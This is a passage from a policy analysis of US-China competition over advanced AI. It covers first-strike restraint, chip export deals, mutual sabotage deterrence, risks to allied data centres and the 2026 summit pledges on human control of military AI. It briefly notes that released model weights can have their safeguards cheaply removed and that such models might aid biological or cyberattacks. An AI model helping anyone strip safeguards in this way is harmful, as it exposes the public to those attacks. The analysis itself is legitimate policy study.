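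Congress could also claim a larger say over a first strike. The president already has to report a use of force within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days if Congress doesn't approve them. But the government argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya weren't "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes in Syria weren't war in the constitutional sense. A 2014 bill on consulting Congress covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI weapons might involve no service members and end sooner, so any new law would need a different definition of combat to cover it.

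Three other ideas are more speculative. The United States could place chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if Washington attacked. It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or missiles that disable themselves over a rival's territory. Or it could set its military data centres to lock automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar trigger, which restored UN sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Patell and Guest admit that these ideas are far outside current policy and that Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

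Even modest measures can backfire, since new rules for AI weapons may lead a rival to think such weapons are close. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is also unhelpful, because a Chinese official would have little reason to rely on the limits a company writes into its models if the US government punishes companies for insisting on them.

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to prove to a rival that is certain of both American dominance and hostile American intentions. Real governments are less certain, so a partly credible promise of restraint may be enough to prevent an attack. If the rival expects to catch up, the promise may need to last only a few years.

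### The dangers of holding back

Deference can also mean selling chips, which may not stay with the buyer, as smuggling into China has shown. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about terrorists and small hostile states, which the threat of sabotage may not deter. They want chips that can report their location.

Legal sales also strengthen the buyer. Powell discusses disputes over things that are sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon had found that two states can make a series of small concessions without war as long as each one shifts the balance of power only slightly. War becomes likely when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, causes a large, sudden shift. Powell adds that the shift has to be fairly large if war destroys much of what the states are fighting over.

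Chip sales are probably closer to the gradual case, since a buyer needs months to install the chips and train a model on them. But approving the very large purchase that ByteDance and Alibaba proposed for their South-East Asian data centres would have been closer to a jump. Officials can manage this risk better by limiting each sale than by approving a very large one and hoping to reverse it later.

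A leader that holds back could also lose its lead, as in Roussel and colleagues' Subversion outcome. The effect of a pause depends on the size of the lead, and estimates of that differ widely. After meeting Xi in September 2026, Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News, and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". IFP estimates about six and a half months. A six-month pause would leave at least half the lead by Trump's figure and almost none by IFP's. Losing the lead might not calm the rivalry either, because in the model the two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

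A leading power that holds back without stating its limits may invite a rival to test them. In the 1930s Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Germany because they weren't sure what Hitler wanted. By August 1939 the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate him. After Britain backed down over Czechoslovakia, Hitler had some reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. Powell accepts that this uncertainty mattered but doubts that it explains the whole war, since Germany planned an invasion of Britain in 1940, when Britain's resolve was fairly clear.

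The reversals over limits on Nvidia's chips sent a similarly mixed signal, since Chinese buyers could reasonably expect the next limit to change too. Patell and Guest see a related danger in promises of restraint, because once a government shows it can bind itself, a rival may press it to accept further limits. They would therefore have the government promise only to respect sovereignty.

Finally, sharing can spread dangerous abilities. A developer that releases a model's weights can't correct a mistake afterwards, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the model's safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that terrorists could use such models to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and they want governments to keep the most dangerous weights secure. Kimi K3's results in the British and American hacking tests now provide evidence for the concern about cyberattacks. Offering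 a model only online is safer, but it leaves customers dependent on the developer.

China's draft export rules would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing malicious code. US and Chinese interests overlap more here than the two governments' other policies suggest, because neither would lose its lead by keeping such models out of private hands.

### Risks with allies

Pressure on allies such as Canada and the Netherlands mainly leads them to hedge and to cooperate less on enforcement, and the United States has no reason to fear a preventive attack from them. Giving allies access risks diversion, and it also puts American-run data centres on their territory, where an American adversary may attack them, as Iran did in the UAE.

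Protecting such sites could also alarm a rival. The reported plan to put parts of the Emirati campus underground is a prudent defence against Iran. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that under MAIM, even rumours of hardened data centres could make a rival suspect a bid for dominance. Sites that mainly serve customers should cause less alarm than a buried training cluster, if the rival can tell the difference. No published American agreement specifies how Washington would respond to an attack on an American data centre in a partner country, so neither the host nor the attacker knows.

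Reassuring a rival can also worry allies. An American pledge never to strike first might ease China's fears but alarm Japan or South Korea, which rely on American protection. Patell and Guest note that the United States justified its 2025 strikes on Iran partly as the defence of another nation, and a future president could break a promise of restraint on the same grounds. To be believable, a promise to China would therefore have to specify what the United States may still do for its allies.

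### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House text in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese text is almost identical but uses the term AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*, an Institute for Security and Technology analysis, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

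The governments also agreed to complete a memorandum on preventing military crises. A working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November but announced no specific agreements, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to reopen it, but they have made little use of it.

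Later in November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the governments were still establishing the incident channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's account that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and AI should not launch major military actions on its own. The understanding does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted a vaguer version from the Chinese state news agency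 Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as a major military action or how much a human must do to count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target picked by an AI system is involved but has little control over the decision.

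The published terms also don't define an AI incident or require either side to report one. They don't mention sabotage of AI projects, inspections, limits on training or how either country would use a decisive lead. A working channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake, for example by letting one government ask whether the other caused a failure at a data centre. It would help with Fearon's first cause of war, poor information, but not with the second, because a hotline can't make a promise about future power more believable.

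The summits did little to change the economic contest. Bessent said the agreement on military AI was separate from the competition, and called a continued American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Decisions on lower tariffs and the trade truce seemed likely to wait until the leaders' next meeting, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
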